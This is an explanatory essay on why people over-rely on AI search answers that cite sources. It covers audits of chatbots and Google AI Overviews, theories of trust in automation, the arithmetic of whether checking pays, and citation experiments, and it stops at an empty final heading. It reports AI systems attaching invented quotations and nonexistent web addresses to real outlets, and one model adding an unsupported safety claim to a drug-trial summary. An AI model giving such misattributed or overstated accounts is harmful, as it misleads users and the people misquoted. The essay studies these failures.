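# Over-reliance on AI answers that come with sources

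## What over-reliance means when an answer comes with sources

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept an answer from it that is wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI search tools such as Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above Google's search results) now attach links to much of what they write. These links should make wrong answers easy to catch, but many readers never open them, and some links do not support the sentences beside them.

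On 29 May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, why Birmingham's bin men had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", the answer included a statement from a Birmingham City Council spokesperson about measures to support employees whose work was changing, followed by a numbered link to a BBC News article. The statement is not in that article, and the BBC's journalists could not find it anywhere else. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC on a test of AI assistants by 22 public broadcasters. Suppose a Birmingham resident reads the answer, sees the BBC link and repeats the statement to a neighbour without opening the article.

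Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance, the opposite error, as the share of right answers that people reject. A driver under-relies if he asks whether his parking permit covers Sundays, gets the correct answer with a link to the council's page, but doesn't believe it and pays for parking anyway. Because the two shares have different denominators, they can seem inconsistent with a simple success rate. If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, someone who accepts every answer scores zero on under-reliance and 100 per cent on over-reliance, although 90 of her 100 decisions were correct.

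Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right on a given question. In the broadcasters' test, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant fault, not counting sourcing faults, compared with 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Someone with calibrated trust would accept the World Cup answer without checking it, but would open a source to check the death toll.

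Overconfidence means being more sure of an answer than its chance of being right justifies. If a quiz player is 95 per cent sure of each chatbot answer but only 70 per cent of the answers are right, she is overconfident about all of them, including the right ones.

Overextension means using an AI answer, or trust earned on one task, beyond what the evidence behind it covers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact on its daily questioning of leading chatbots, describes a pattern that can lead users to overextend an answer: several chatbots presented rules from one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. A tenant in Glasgow who acts on an answer that is correct only for England has overextended it. Trust is overextended when, for example, a cook lets a chatbot handle his tax return because it gives him good recipes.

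Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, and either can occur without the other. A clerk five minutes from a deadline may paste in an answer she doubts, while an editor who trusts the same tool may still open every link because his newspaper requires it. Researchers therefore can't tell from a survey of people's trust in AI what they do with its answers. They also can't tell from a log of unopened links what people believed, since some may have known the answer already.

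A claim can also lack support without being wrong. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives examples of wrong claims and unsupported ones. One Overview called Artemis II a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but its cited pages describe a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A reader who accepts that claim has over-relied. Another Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticketing site AXS. That claim may well be true, but none of the cited pages mentions AXS, so they give a reader no grounds for accepting it.

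### How a citation gets attached to an answer

Products differ, and companies disclose only part of how theirs work. The sequence is broadly this:

1. The system settles whether to search, or whether to show an AI answer at all. A chatbot can also answer purely from patterns its model picked up in training, and then no retrieved page stands behind the text. Google shows Overviews selectively. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7 per cent of 55,393 trending searches, but for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions.
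2. Software turns the question into search queries, often several at once. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guidance for website owners. A question about fixing a weedy lawn might set off separate searches for herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention.
3. A search index returns pages, and the system selects some of them. These need not be the pages that an ordinary search would put first: on average, about 30 per cent of the sites cited in an Overview appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same query.
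4. A language model receives the question together with the retrieved text and composes an answer word by word. It draws on that text and on its training, and it may merge several pages into one sentence.
5. The links go on. Some models write the citation markers as they write the sentences; other systems match finished sentences to pages afterwards.
6. The interface displays the result. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, looked at nine chatbots and found links inside the running text in all of them. Seven also offered a preview when the user hovered over a link.

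Engineers call the combination of searching and writing retrieval-augmented generation. Nothing in the process guarantees that a sentence agrees with the page it cites, though Google argues, plausibly, that a model tied to retrieved pages is less likely to make things up. Sometimes a claim comes from somewhere other than the cited page. Xu and colleagues attribute the temperatures and wind speeds in AI Overviews about the weather to Google's own data feeds, but the links went to forecast pages, whose text had often changed by the time the researchers collected it.

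### Four ways a citation fails

Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave the broadcasters' journalists web addresses that looked credible but did not exist, including a few on the broadcasters' own sites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, worried that readers would think it had removed stories on polarising topics without explanation. Lawyers have included similar invented citations in court filings. Still, an invented source is the easiest fault to catch, because a reader only has to click the link to find that the page doesn't exist.

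Other links lead to real pages about something else. When the Flemish broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it returned nine VRT links, including an article on abolishing first-class train seats and another on a 2012 mumps outbreak. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like thorough research but support nothing.

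A cited page that covers the right subject but lacks the claim is harder to spot, because a reader has to go through the whole page to establish that the claim is missing. The Birmingham quotation is one example. In another, Perplexity credited the German news programme *Tagesschau* with describing Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the linked piece contains no such description. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the figures in the answer were in neither of its sources, and SRF's journalist found them nearly impossible to verify.

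Some cited pages support a narrower claim than the one in the answer. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial's conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3, a language model from Meta, called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and added the claim that the drug is safe. Someone who checks the trial report will find the right drug, the right patients and a favourable result, and may well conclude that it supports the summary.

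### How common the faults are

Four audits published in 2025 and 2026 give some idea. They judged different things on different systems, so their percentages do not line up.

| Audit | Systems | When | What the auditors judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews in the US | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | Whether the cited pages support each of 98,020 claims |
| EBU and BBC | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Late May and early June 2025 | Quality and sourcing of 2,709 answers to news questions |
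| Ouyang and Narechania | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3, Hunyuan-TurboS, Mistral Medium 3, Perplexity, Qwen3 | 1 to 7 July 2025 | Quality of 1,517 references |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2, Claude 2; then ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek | First four chosen in January 2024; other six tested in March 2025 | Whether 4,900 summaries of research go further than the originals |

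The paper by Xu and colleagues is the source of news reports in November 2026, such as Petrova's *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (2026), that about one in nine claims in Google's Overviews lacks support. The researchers ran trending searches and saved each Overview along with the text of the pages it cited. They used a language model, Grok 4.1, to split each Overview into single factual claims and compare every claim with the pages. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The researchers found that 11.0 per cent of claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0 per cent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on the remaining 1.4 per cent.

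People read whole answers, though, and an Overview contained about 13 claims on average. Some 58 per cent of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim, but only 2.7 per cent had more unsupported claims than supported ones.

The figure of 11 per cent for unsupported claims may be too high. The researchers did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which Overviews cite fairly often. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Forecasts and school-closure notices that changed before the researchers saved them also raise the rate unfairly. But the figure could also be too low, because the researchers counted as supported a further 4.4 per cent of claims that the pages back only loosely. For example, one Overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars, but the page with that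 time was about the 2025 ceremony. This is overextension, and the researchers included it in the 89 per cent of claims they counted as supported. The sample is also skewed towards sport, which made up half the searches. Health had the highest rate of support among the 19 topics, at 94.8 per cent.

PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) describes changes that Google announced on 6 May 2026, two weeks after the last search in the audit. They are meant to make the links in its AI answers more visible and to tell users more about a page before they click. This may help people who want to check an answer, but making a link more visible doesn't correct one that leads to the wrong page.

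Whether an answer is accurate is measured separately from whether its sources support it, because an answer can be right with a useless link, or wrong because it accurately repeats a page that is wrong. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports a test of Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches by the AI company Oumi. Oumi found 85 per cent of the answers accurate in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The remaining 9 per cent is an error rate, which is a different measure from the unsupported rate of 11 per cent. Google objected that the test set contains wrong reference answers.

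A reputable name on the link is a weak guide too. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the claims had support. Ouyang and Narechania found a similar pattern when they scored references from nine systems out of four each for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. ChatGPT had the highest average total, 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.65. Alibaba's Qwen ranked second for the authority of its sources but last for their relevance and accuracy. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a nonexistent reference got the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance but could keep a good mark for authority if it bore a respected publisher's name. A reader who trusts a link because of the name on it makes the same mistake. One author rated the references first and then settled the scores with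 the other, so small differences between systems mean little.

The results for news are worse, and older. EBU and BBC journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31 per cent of answers. Gemini raised the average, with problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini the figure would be about 18 per cent. Besides citations that don't support the answer, the category includes answers with no source at all, which came mostly from Gemini. Each question also came with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which probably produced some of the false attributions to broadcasters. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Between the BBC's first round of tests and this one, the share of its answers with a significant fault of any kind fell from 51 to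 37 per cent, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. For a product in wide use in 2026, the Overviews audit's range of roughly 5 to 11 per cent of claims is the better guide.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for answers that go a little further than their source, which none of these three audits was designed to catch. They gave the models the text to summarise, so a bad search could not be the cause. They checked for three changes: a finding about particular people turned into a statement about a whole category, a past-tense result put into the present tense, and a description turned into a recommendation. Broader conclusions of these kinds appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. On the plain prompt, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained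 a broader conclusion, while summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For full-length medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical newsletter. The odds of a broader conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee applied a strict standard. They counted changing "was associated" to "is associated" as overgeneralising, and they did not assess whether the broader statement was true. Many of the changes they counted would mislead nobody, but the dulaglutide summary could mislead a doctor.

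In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate one-sentence research findings, and gave the same task to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Compared with most scientists, laypeople thought that unqualified statements, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", were more credible and applied to more people. The two models rated them higher still. So if a summary leaves out a qualification, a lay reader is unlikely to supply it.

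## Theories of trust and the cost of checking

Anyone who opened the links and read the pages would catch most of these faults, so the damage depends largely on how often people do so. Long before chatbots, engineers and psychologists studied a version of this problem among pilots, ships' officers and factory operators whose machines were usually right.

### Misuse, disuse and complacency

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review, opens with cases of people relying on automation too much or too little. When the automatic navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

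In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two errors in using automation, misuse (relying on it too much) and disuse (neglecting it). Over-reliance and under-reliance are the same errors counted answer by answer. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who have to work with it. A law firm that buys an AI research tool, doubles everyone's caseload and leaves no time for opening sources would be committing abuse in this sense, and its staff would then misuse the tool.

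Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which multiply when designers forget how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose a chatbot flags doubtful answers, catching 80 per cent of wrong answers and mistakenly marking 10 per cent of right ones. If only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the flag will appear on 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones. Users who find that six flags in seven are mistaken will soon ignore them all, including the 16 correct ones.

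*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on why people stop watching a machine that might fail. Complacency arises when someone has several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence, leads people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A doctor who accepted the summary of the dulaglutide trial could make both mistakes, believing a safety claim that the trial's conclusion did not make and failing to notice that the dose was missing.

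Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. On their account, a solicitor who skims an AI summary between two phone calls never really looks at the links, which is different from weighing them up and deciding against them. This probably explains less about chatbots than about cockpits, because chatbot users can usually read at their own pace, but it fits an office worker with six windows open.

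A trusting temperament explains over-reliance less well than one might expect. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of a machine's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. This is a guess, but the surprising result is a reason not to infer from a questionnaire who will be careless.

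### Matching trust to what the system can do

Lee and See define trust as an attitude towards someone or something that might help us reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and we have something to lose. Beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. The Birmingham resident believes that a BBC link means the BBC published the quotation, so he trusts the answer, intends to pass it on, and then does so.

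They define calibration as the match between the level of trust and the system's capability, and resolution as how far trust changes when capability changes. A chatbot might get 95 per cent of questions about capital cities right, but only 55 per cent of questions about last week's council meetings. A user who asks equally many of each, and always puts the chance of a correct answer at 75 per cent, is right on average. But because her trust has no resolution, she wastes time checking answers about capitals and accepts mistakes about the council. To match her trust to the chatbot's accuracy on each question, she would need both calibration and resolution.

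Trust also has to match the abilities of each part of the system, which Lee and See call functional specificity. An AI search tool may be good at finding relevant pages but bad at quoting them, and a user impressed by its searching may come to trust its quotations. Temporal specificity means that trust keeps up with changes in the system. Google's Overviews became more accurate between Oumi's two tests, so an opinion formed at the time of the first was out of date by the second. A chatbot can even change between questions, if it searches the web for one and answers the next from its training.

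Researchers have not settled on a term for the kind of trust or reliance they want from users. The keywords of a systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) include "appropriate trust", "warranted trust", "justified trust" and "appropriate reliance". Trust can meet one of these standards without meeting another. For example, someone who believes a correct answer because it sounds confident happens to be right, but she trusts it without good grounds and will believe the next confident answer too.

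Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a system into performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Performance is the most direct evidence, but with a chatbot it is often the hardest to get, because people ask questions they don't know the answers to and so can't see how well it did. They have to infer performance from something else. Links are evidence about process, since they are a sign that the system looked things up. It usually did, and that is some reason for confidence. But the audits found that a system can retrieve a page and still cite it for a sentence the page does not support.

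### Trust as not monitoring

The moral philosopher Annette Baier saw the absence of checking as close to the essence of trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were depending on his habits and not on his good will towards them. For Baier, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm something we care about, while not expecting that they will.

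Trusting people also means giving them discretion. We do not tell a surgeon or a plumber exactly what to do, and we could not judge every step if we watched. Baier (1991) concluded in her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, that trust "is an alternative to vigilance". The truster puts off asking for an account and waits to see how things turn out. This makes trust valuable, because nobody can look after everything that matters to her without help. It also makes trust dangerous, because a person with discretion can misuse it and hide the fact.

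Strictly applied, this account rules out trusting a chatbot. Baier insists that trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability. If a man's bank has a standing order to send flowers on a friend's birthday each year, she can count on the flowers, but she'd be speaking ironically if she said she trusted him to remember. A language model is more like the standing order than like a friend who remembers, at least if it has no good will to depend on. But Baier counts firms among those we can trust, and many users of an AI search tool may be trusting the company rather than the tool. Someone who thinks "Google wouldn't put that at the top of the page if it were nonsense" is depending partly on Google's care for its users and partly on its concern for its profits, much as Baier's shopper depends on the grocer not to sell poisoned food.

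Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, narrow Baier's account of trust to an idea they can measure, "trust as anti-monitoring". The more someone trusts a mechanic, for example, the less she supervises the repair. The researchers treat citations as a means of monitoring. They predict that being able to check an answer raises trust whether or not anyone checks, and that actual checking is a sign of lower trust. They tested both predictions with a live chatbot.

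A citation gives readers a way to check an answer, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. If trust is the willingness not to monitor, and a citation increases trust, then the citation also weakens the reader's motive to open the source. The readers it reassures most would therefore be the least likely to find out whether the source supports the answer.

Readers can often reasonably trust a human author's citations without checking them. A historian who gives page references lets any reader check her sources, and she has a reputation to lose, so even a reader who never looks up a footnote can infer that she probably didn't invent it. This inference works because somebody else may check, and a published book has reviewers, rivals and thousands of readers who might. A chatbot writes an answer for one person, and if that person doesn't check it, nobody will. The model also has no reputation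 to lose when a link turns out to be wrong, although its maker might lose some if enough users noticed.

Ding and colleagues offer a different reason for the reassurance. People take others' endorsement as a sign that something is sound, which psychologists call social proof, and a link looks like an endorsement. But the BBC stands behind only its own article, not Perplexity's account of it, and in the Birmingham case it objected to that account.

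Under Baier's test for the moral soundness of trust, trust is corrupt to the extent that one side relies on something in the other, such as ignorance or gullibility, that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. Suppose a company kept its links mainly because they made answers look well researched, and counted on few people opening them. The arrangement would fail the test because users who learned this would start opening the links. It would pass if the links supported the answers, since users could then learn exactly why the company was confident without becoming less confident themselves.

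Baier did not conclude that people should check everything, because checking can itself damage trust. She called trust "a fragile plant" that may die if its roots are dug up, even when they were healthy. The chapter *Baier's Hume* lists two opposite disorders from her later work: checking constantly, and trusting so much that one dares not check for fear of giving offence. Many people know the second from working with a touchy colleague. It should not arise with a chatbot, which most users can question without embarrassment, so if they still don't check its answers, there must be other reasons.

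### Fast thinking, or a sensible economy

Psychologists often explain over-reliance by the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, analytical thinking (System 2). An explanation attached to an AI answer is supposed to prompt slow thinking, so that the reader works through it and spots any flaw. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, review a large body of work in which explanations instead led people to follow the AI more, even when it was wrong. One possible reason they give is that people respond to fluent wording and superficial signs of expertise without engaging with the content. Readers may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy, or lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. "Cognitive surrender" is a recent name for an extreme case, in which someone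 adopts the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

Kim and colleagues point out that sources could reduce over-reliance if people click on them and read them, or increase it if people treat them as signs of credibility.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit, and that over-reliance is therefore not simply built into human thinking. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay, whereas a reflex would be unlikely to vary much with effort or money. Explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, where they saved people a lot of work in checking the AI's suggestion.

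The central claim of Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't permit easy verification, however the system explains itself. A maze is an exception, because a path drawn on the screen practically proves where the exit is. Citations vary in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can test a quotation by searching for its words on the cited page, but figures like those in ChatGPT's answer about Chinese exports are far harder to trace.

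The cost account fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong answer would cost a reader $100, a check finds 80 per cent of errors, and checking takes ten minutes of her time at $18 an hour, or $3. If 1 answer in 20 is wrong, a check saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4.00 on average, so she should check. If only 1 in 50 is wrong, the saving falls to $1.60, which is less than the check costs. She breaks even at an error rate of 3.75 per cent, or about 1 in 27.

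A link usually lowers *c*, since the reader does not have to search for a page herself. Its effect on *d* depends on the error. One click is enough to expose an invented web address. But suppose a summary goes slightly beyond its source, and spending 20 minutes with the original, at a cost of $6, gives the reader a 30 per cent chance of noticing. With an error rate of 1 in 20 and a loss of $100 per error, that check is worth $1.50. A sensible person will skip it, so even careful readers have the least reason to look for the subtlest errors. If the cited page itself is wrong, the reader has to look elsewhere to find out, which raises *c* again.

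The formula leaves out the chance that a check goes wrong, for instance when a reader finds an outdated page and rejects a correct answer. It also treats the decision as a calculation, which hardly anyone performs before clicking a link. Still, people can think fast and also weigh effort against stakes. They can respond to both, as the maze experiments found, while estimating *p* from how fluent an answer sounds or how many links it has. They then decide sensibly whether to check, given their estimate of *p*, but the estimate itself is bad.

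### When leaving answers unchecked is reasonable

The formula supports a strong argument that unopened links need not be a cause for alarm. If 1 answer in 50 is wrong, a user who checks all 100 of her answers spends $300 to avoid $160 in losses. Accepting them all unchecked is the best policy available to her, but a researcher would give it the worst possible score for over-reliance because she accepts every wrong answer.

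Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the user's strategy. Suppose a user accepts a set of answers, two of which are wrong. Judged by outcome, she relied inappropriately on those two. Her strategy was still sound if she could not have known which two were wrong and accepting every answer had the better expected result. Most experiments judge by outcome, so their over-reliance figures count mistakes. Showing that users were careless takes a further argument that checking would have been worth the effort.

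But the reply assumes she knows *p*. If she believes that 1 answer in 50 is wrong when the truth is 1 in 10, she will value a check at $1.60 when it is worth $8.00, and experience may not correct her belief. Suppose she checks 10 of her answers, chosen at random, and again catches 80 per cent of the errors in the answers she checks. The chance that she finds no errors is 43 per cent if 1 answer in 10 is wrong, and 85 per cent if 1 in 50 is wrong. Finding no errors in ten checks is therefore weak evidence that the tool is good, and most errors in the answers she didn't check will look like correct answers.

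Forty checks would do much better. If 1 answer in 10 is wrong, the chance of finding no errors falls below 4 per cent, at a total cost of $120. That is worth spending for someone who will put hundreds more questions to the same tool, even if no single check seemed worth making. Early checks have a value the formula leaves out, because she can use the results to decide how much to check later. Those results become out of date when the company changes the model.

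When errors are rare, *d* probably falls as well. A person who has opened thirty links and found nothing wrong is likely to skim the thirty-first. If her chance of spotting an error drops from 80 to 40 per cent, a check at 1 error in 20 is worth only $2.00, which is less than it costs. The detection rates of 18.7 and 53.4 per cent in the complacency experiment would both be too low for the check to cover its cost, though that task was quite different from reading a web page.

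An average error rate also doesn't show which answers most need checking. A rate of 1 in 50 could mean that 90% of a user's questions get correct answers, while the other 10% each have a 1 in 5 chance of getting a wrong one. Checking everything would still be wasteful, but checking an answer to one of the risky questions is worth $16, more than five times its cost. The rational policy is therefore to check only those answers. A user who trusts every answer equally cannot follow this policy, because it requires what Lee and See call resolution.

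The person who skips a check may not be the one who bears the loss. The resident who repeats a false quotation to his neighbour loses nothing, but the council's spokesperson might. A newsletter editor might save $3 by not checking a claim that has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, when an error would cost each of her 1,000 readers 50 cents. She comes out ahead, but everybody together is worse off, because the check would have been worth $8.00. Users can therefore cause harm even when they act rationally, which is probably the best argument for making professionals check even when they would not choose to.

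### How researchers measure reliance

Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance do not show what a person would have done without the AI. Researchers who study how people take advice therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask again. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) used this design to define two measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is the share of questions on which people switch to the right answer, out of those they first got wrong and the AI got right. Relative self-reliance is the share on which they keep their answer, out of those they first got right and the AI got wrong.

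In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the AI gets 80 right, and a user's own first answers are right 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI is. Her first answer is wrong on 48 of the 80 questions the AI gets right. If she switches to the AI's answer on 36 of those 48, her relative AI reliance is 75 per cent. Her first answer is right on 8 of the 20 questions the AI gets wrong. If she keeps her answer on 2 of those 8, her relative self-reliance is 25 per cent.

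These measures count only the cases in which her choice between the two answers mattered. This is a drawback when answers come with sources, because it excludes the 12 questions that both she and the AI got wrong. Sticking to her own view would not have helped her on those, but opening a source might have. The design can also alter what it measures, since a person who has just committed to an answer may be slower to accept another, and most people who consult a chatbot haven't written down a guess first.

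Another difficulty is that over-reliance can fall simply because people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. Suppose the same AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and users normally accept 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. After a designer adds a warning that the AI can make mistakes, users accept 60 right answers and 12 wrong ones. When they reject an answer, they use their own, which is right 40 per cent of the time.

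| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% |
| Answers rejected | 8 | 28 |
| Correct in the end | 79.2 | 71.2 |

With the warning, the total correct falls from 76 + 0.4 × 8 = 79.2 to 60 + 0.4 × 28 = 71.2, though the warning would look like a success if a report gave only the over-reliance figure. Accepting every answer would give 80, slightly more than users got before the warning.

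The warning made users less willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Before it, they accepted 95 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 15 points. Afterwards the rates were 75 and 60 per cent, the same gap. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say yes. Its usual index of that ability, which converts both rates to positions on a bell curve before subtracting, fell from 0.80 to 0.42, so by this measure users got worse. Of the 20 extra answers that users rejected, 16 were right and 4 were wrong, the proportion they would have got by picking answers at random.

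Such a warning could still be worth having if wrong answers do enough harm. When people can do without an answer they reject, the warning leads them to reject 4 more wrong answers and 16 more right ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true for drug doses but is unlikely for recipes.

What people do after rejecting an answer matters just as much. With these acceptance figures, the warning raises the number of correct answers only if the replacements for rejected answers are right more than 80 per cent of the time. Users' own guesses fall far short of that. If users instead looked up the answers they had rejected and found the right one 90 per cent of the time, they would end with 83.2 correct answers without the warning and 85.2 with it.

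## Experiments that add or remove citations

To test how citations affect readers, researchers randomly assign people to see either an answer with links or the same kind of answer without them. Any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the links. In the two experiments that measured trust this way, links made people trust answers slightly more. That extra trust doesn't necessarily lead people to accept more wrong answers, and in one experiment people shown links accepted fewer.

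### Links and rated trust

Ding and colleagues built a question-answering website and, on 13 March 2024, paid 303 people two dollars each to ask it ten questions of their own. ChatGPT4 wrote the answers, and the site cut them to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer had no citations, one, or five, shown as small numbers in square brackets. Moving the mouse over a number showed a web address.

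The site searched Google for ChatGPT's finished answer and attached the top results as citations, so they did not show where the answer came from. A "valid" citation was a page on the same subject that might or might not support the answer. For a random subset of the participants who saw citations, the site instead used links it had found for other participants' questions, which could lead to pages on unrelated subjects.

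Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five is small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for factors including age, education and politics, Ding and colleagues estimated that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but by 0.27 points less if it was random.

This leaves random citations only about 0.13 points ahead of none. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their one direct comparison does not support this. It covered only answers whose random links people had hovered over. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly less than answers with no citation, and that difference could also be due to chance.

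The analysis also treats the 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, although each participant gave about ten. Some people rate everything highly, so ten ratings from one person provide less information than ten from ten people. If such differences between people accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in ratings, the true margins of error would be nearly twice the published ones. The effect of having a citation would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for a random citation would not.

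Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger test within weeks of this one. They showed 4,927 American adults the text of Google's AI answers to nine fixed searches, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. For seven of the nine answers, they also tested a version with one broken, invalid or invented reference, which made no detectable difference. They did not alter the other two because Google's references there were already hallucinated.

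Only Ding and colleagues found a penalty for bad links, possibly because a set of entirely irrelevant links is easier to notice than one bad link among several. In both experiments, links produced only a small gain, about 4 per cent of the scale's length in one and 1.5 per cent in the other.

The extra trust is not necessarily a mistake. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, and Ding and colleagues did not check whether ChatGPT's answers were correct. If most of them were, the higher rating of 8.1 may have been more justified than 7.7.

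### Checking and distrust

People rarely checked the citations on Ding and colleagues' site. They hovered over a link on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10 per cent, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. This probably overstates how much they checked, because hovering showed only the link's address, not the page. Of the 101 people shown five citations, 59 hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 shown one. Some of that difference may be accidental, since a stray mouse movement is more likely to hit one of five links than a single link.

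Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as support for their idea, adapted from Baier, that to trust is to refrain from monitoring. But this is only a correlation, because participants chose when to check, even though the researchers randomly assigned who saw citations.

A participant may hover over a citation because she already doubts the answer. Or she may hover out of curiosity, see an unconvincing web address and lower her rating. A third factor could also cause both the hovering and the low rating. For instance, a person who knows a little about the subject may be harder to please and more interested in where the answer came from.

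One result is slight evidence against the idea that checking itself destroys trust. After participants hovered over a random citation and saw that it was irrelevant, their ratings of the next few answers did not fall. But they may have judged each answer separately or barely noticed the address, and 193 checks is a small sample.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar correlation among 208 people who judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Those who trusted the system less made more use of the documents behind its verdicts. At least one participant checked because of doubt, explaining, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

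Li and Aral report the apparent opposite, that people with more trust clicked more, though they spent less time on each result. However, their count included clicks on answers that had no links, so it does not measure how often people checked sources. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to open the source before rating the answer, which would be necessary to find out how checking affects trust.

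### Sources beside wrong answers

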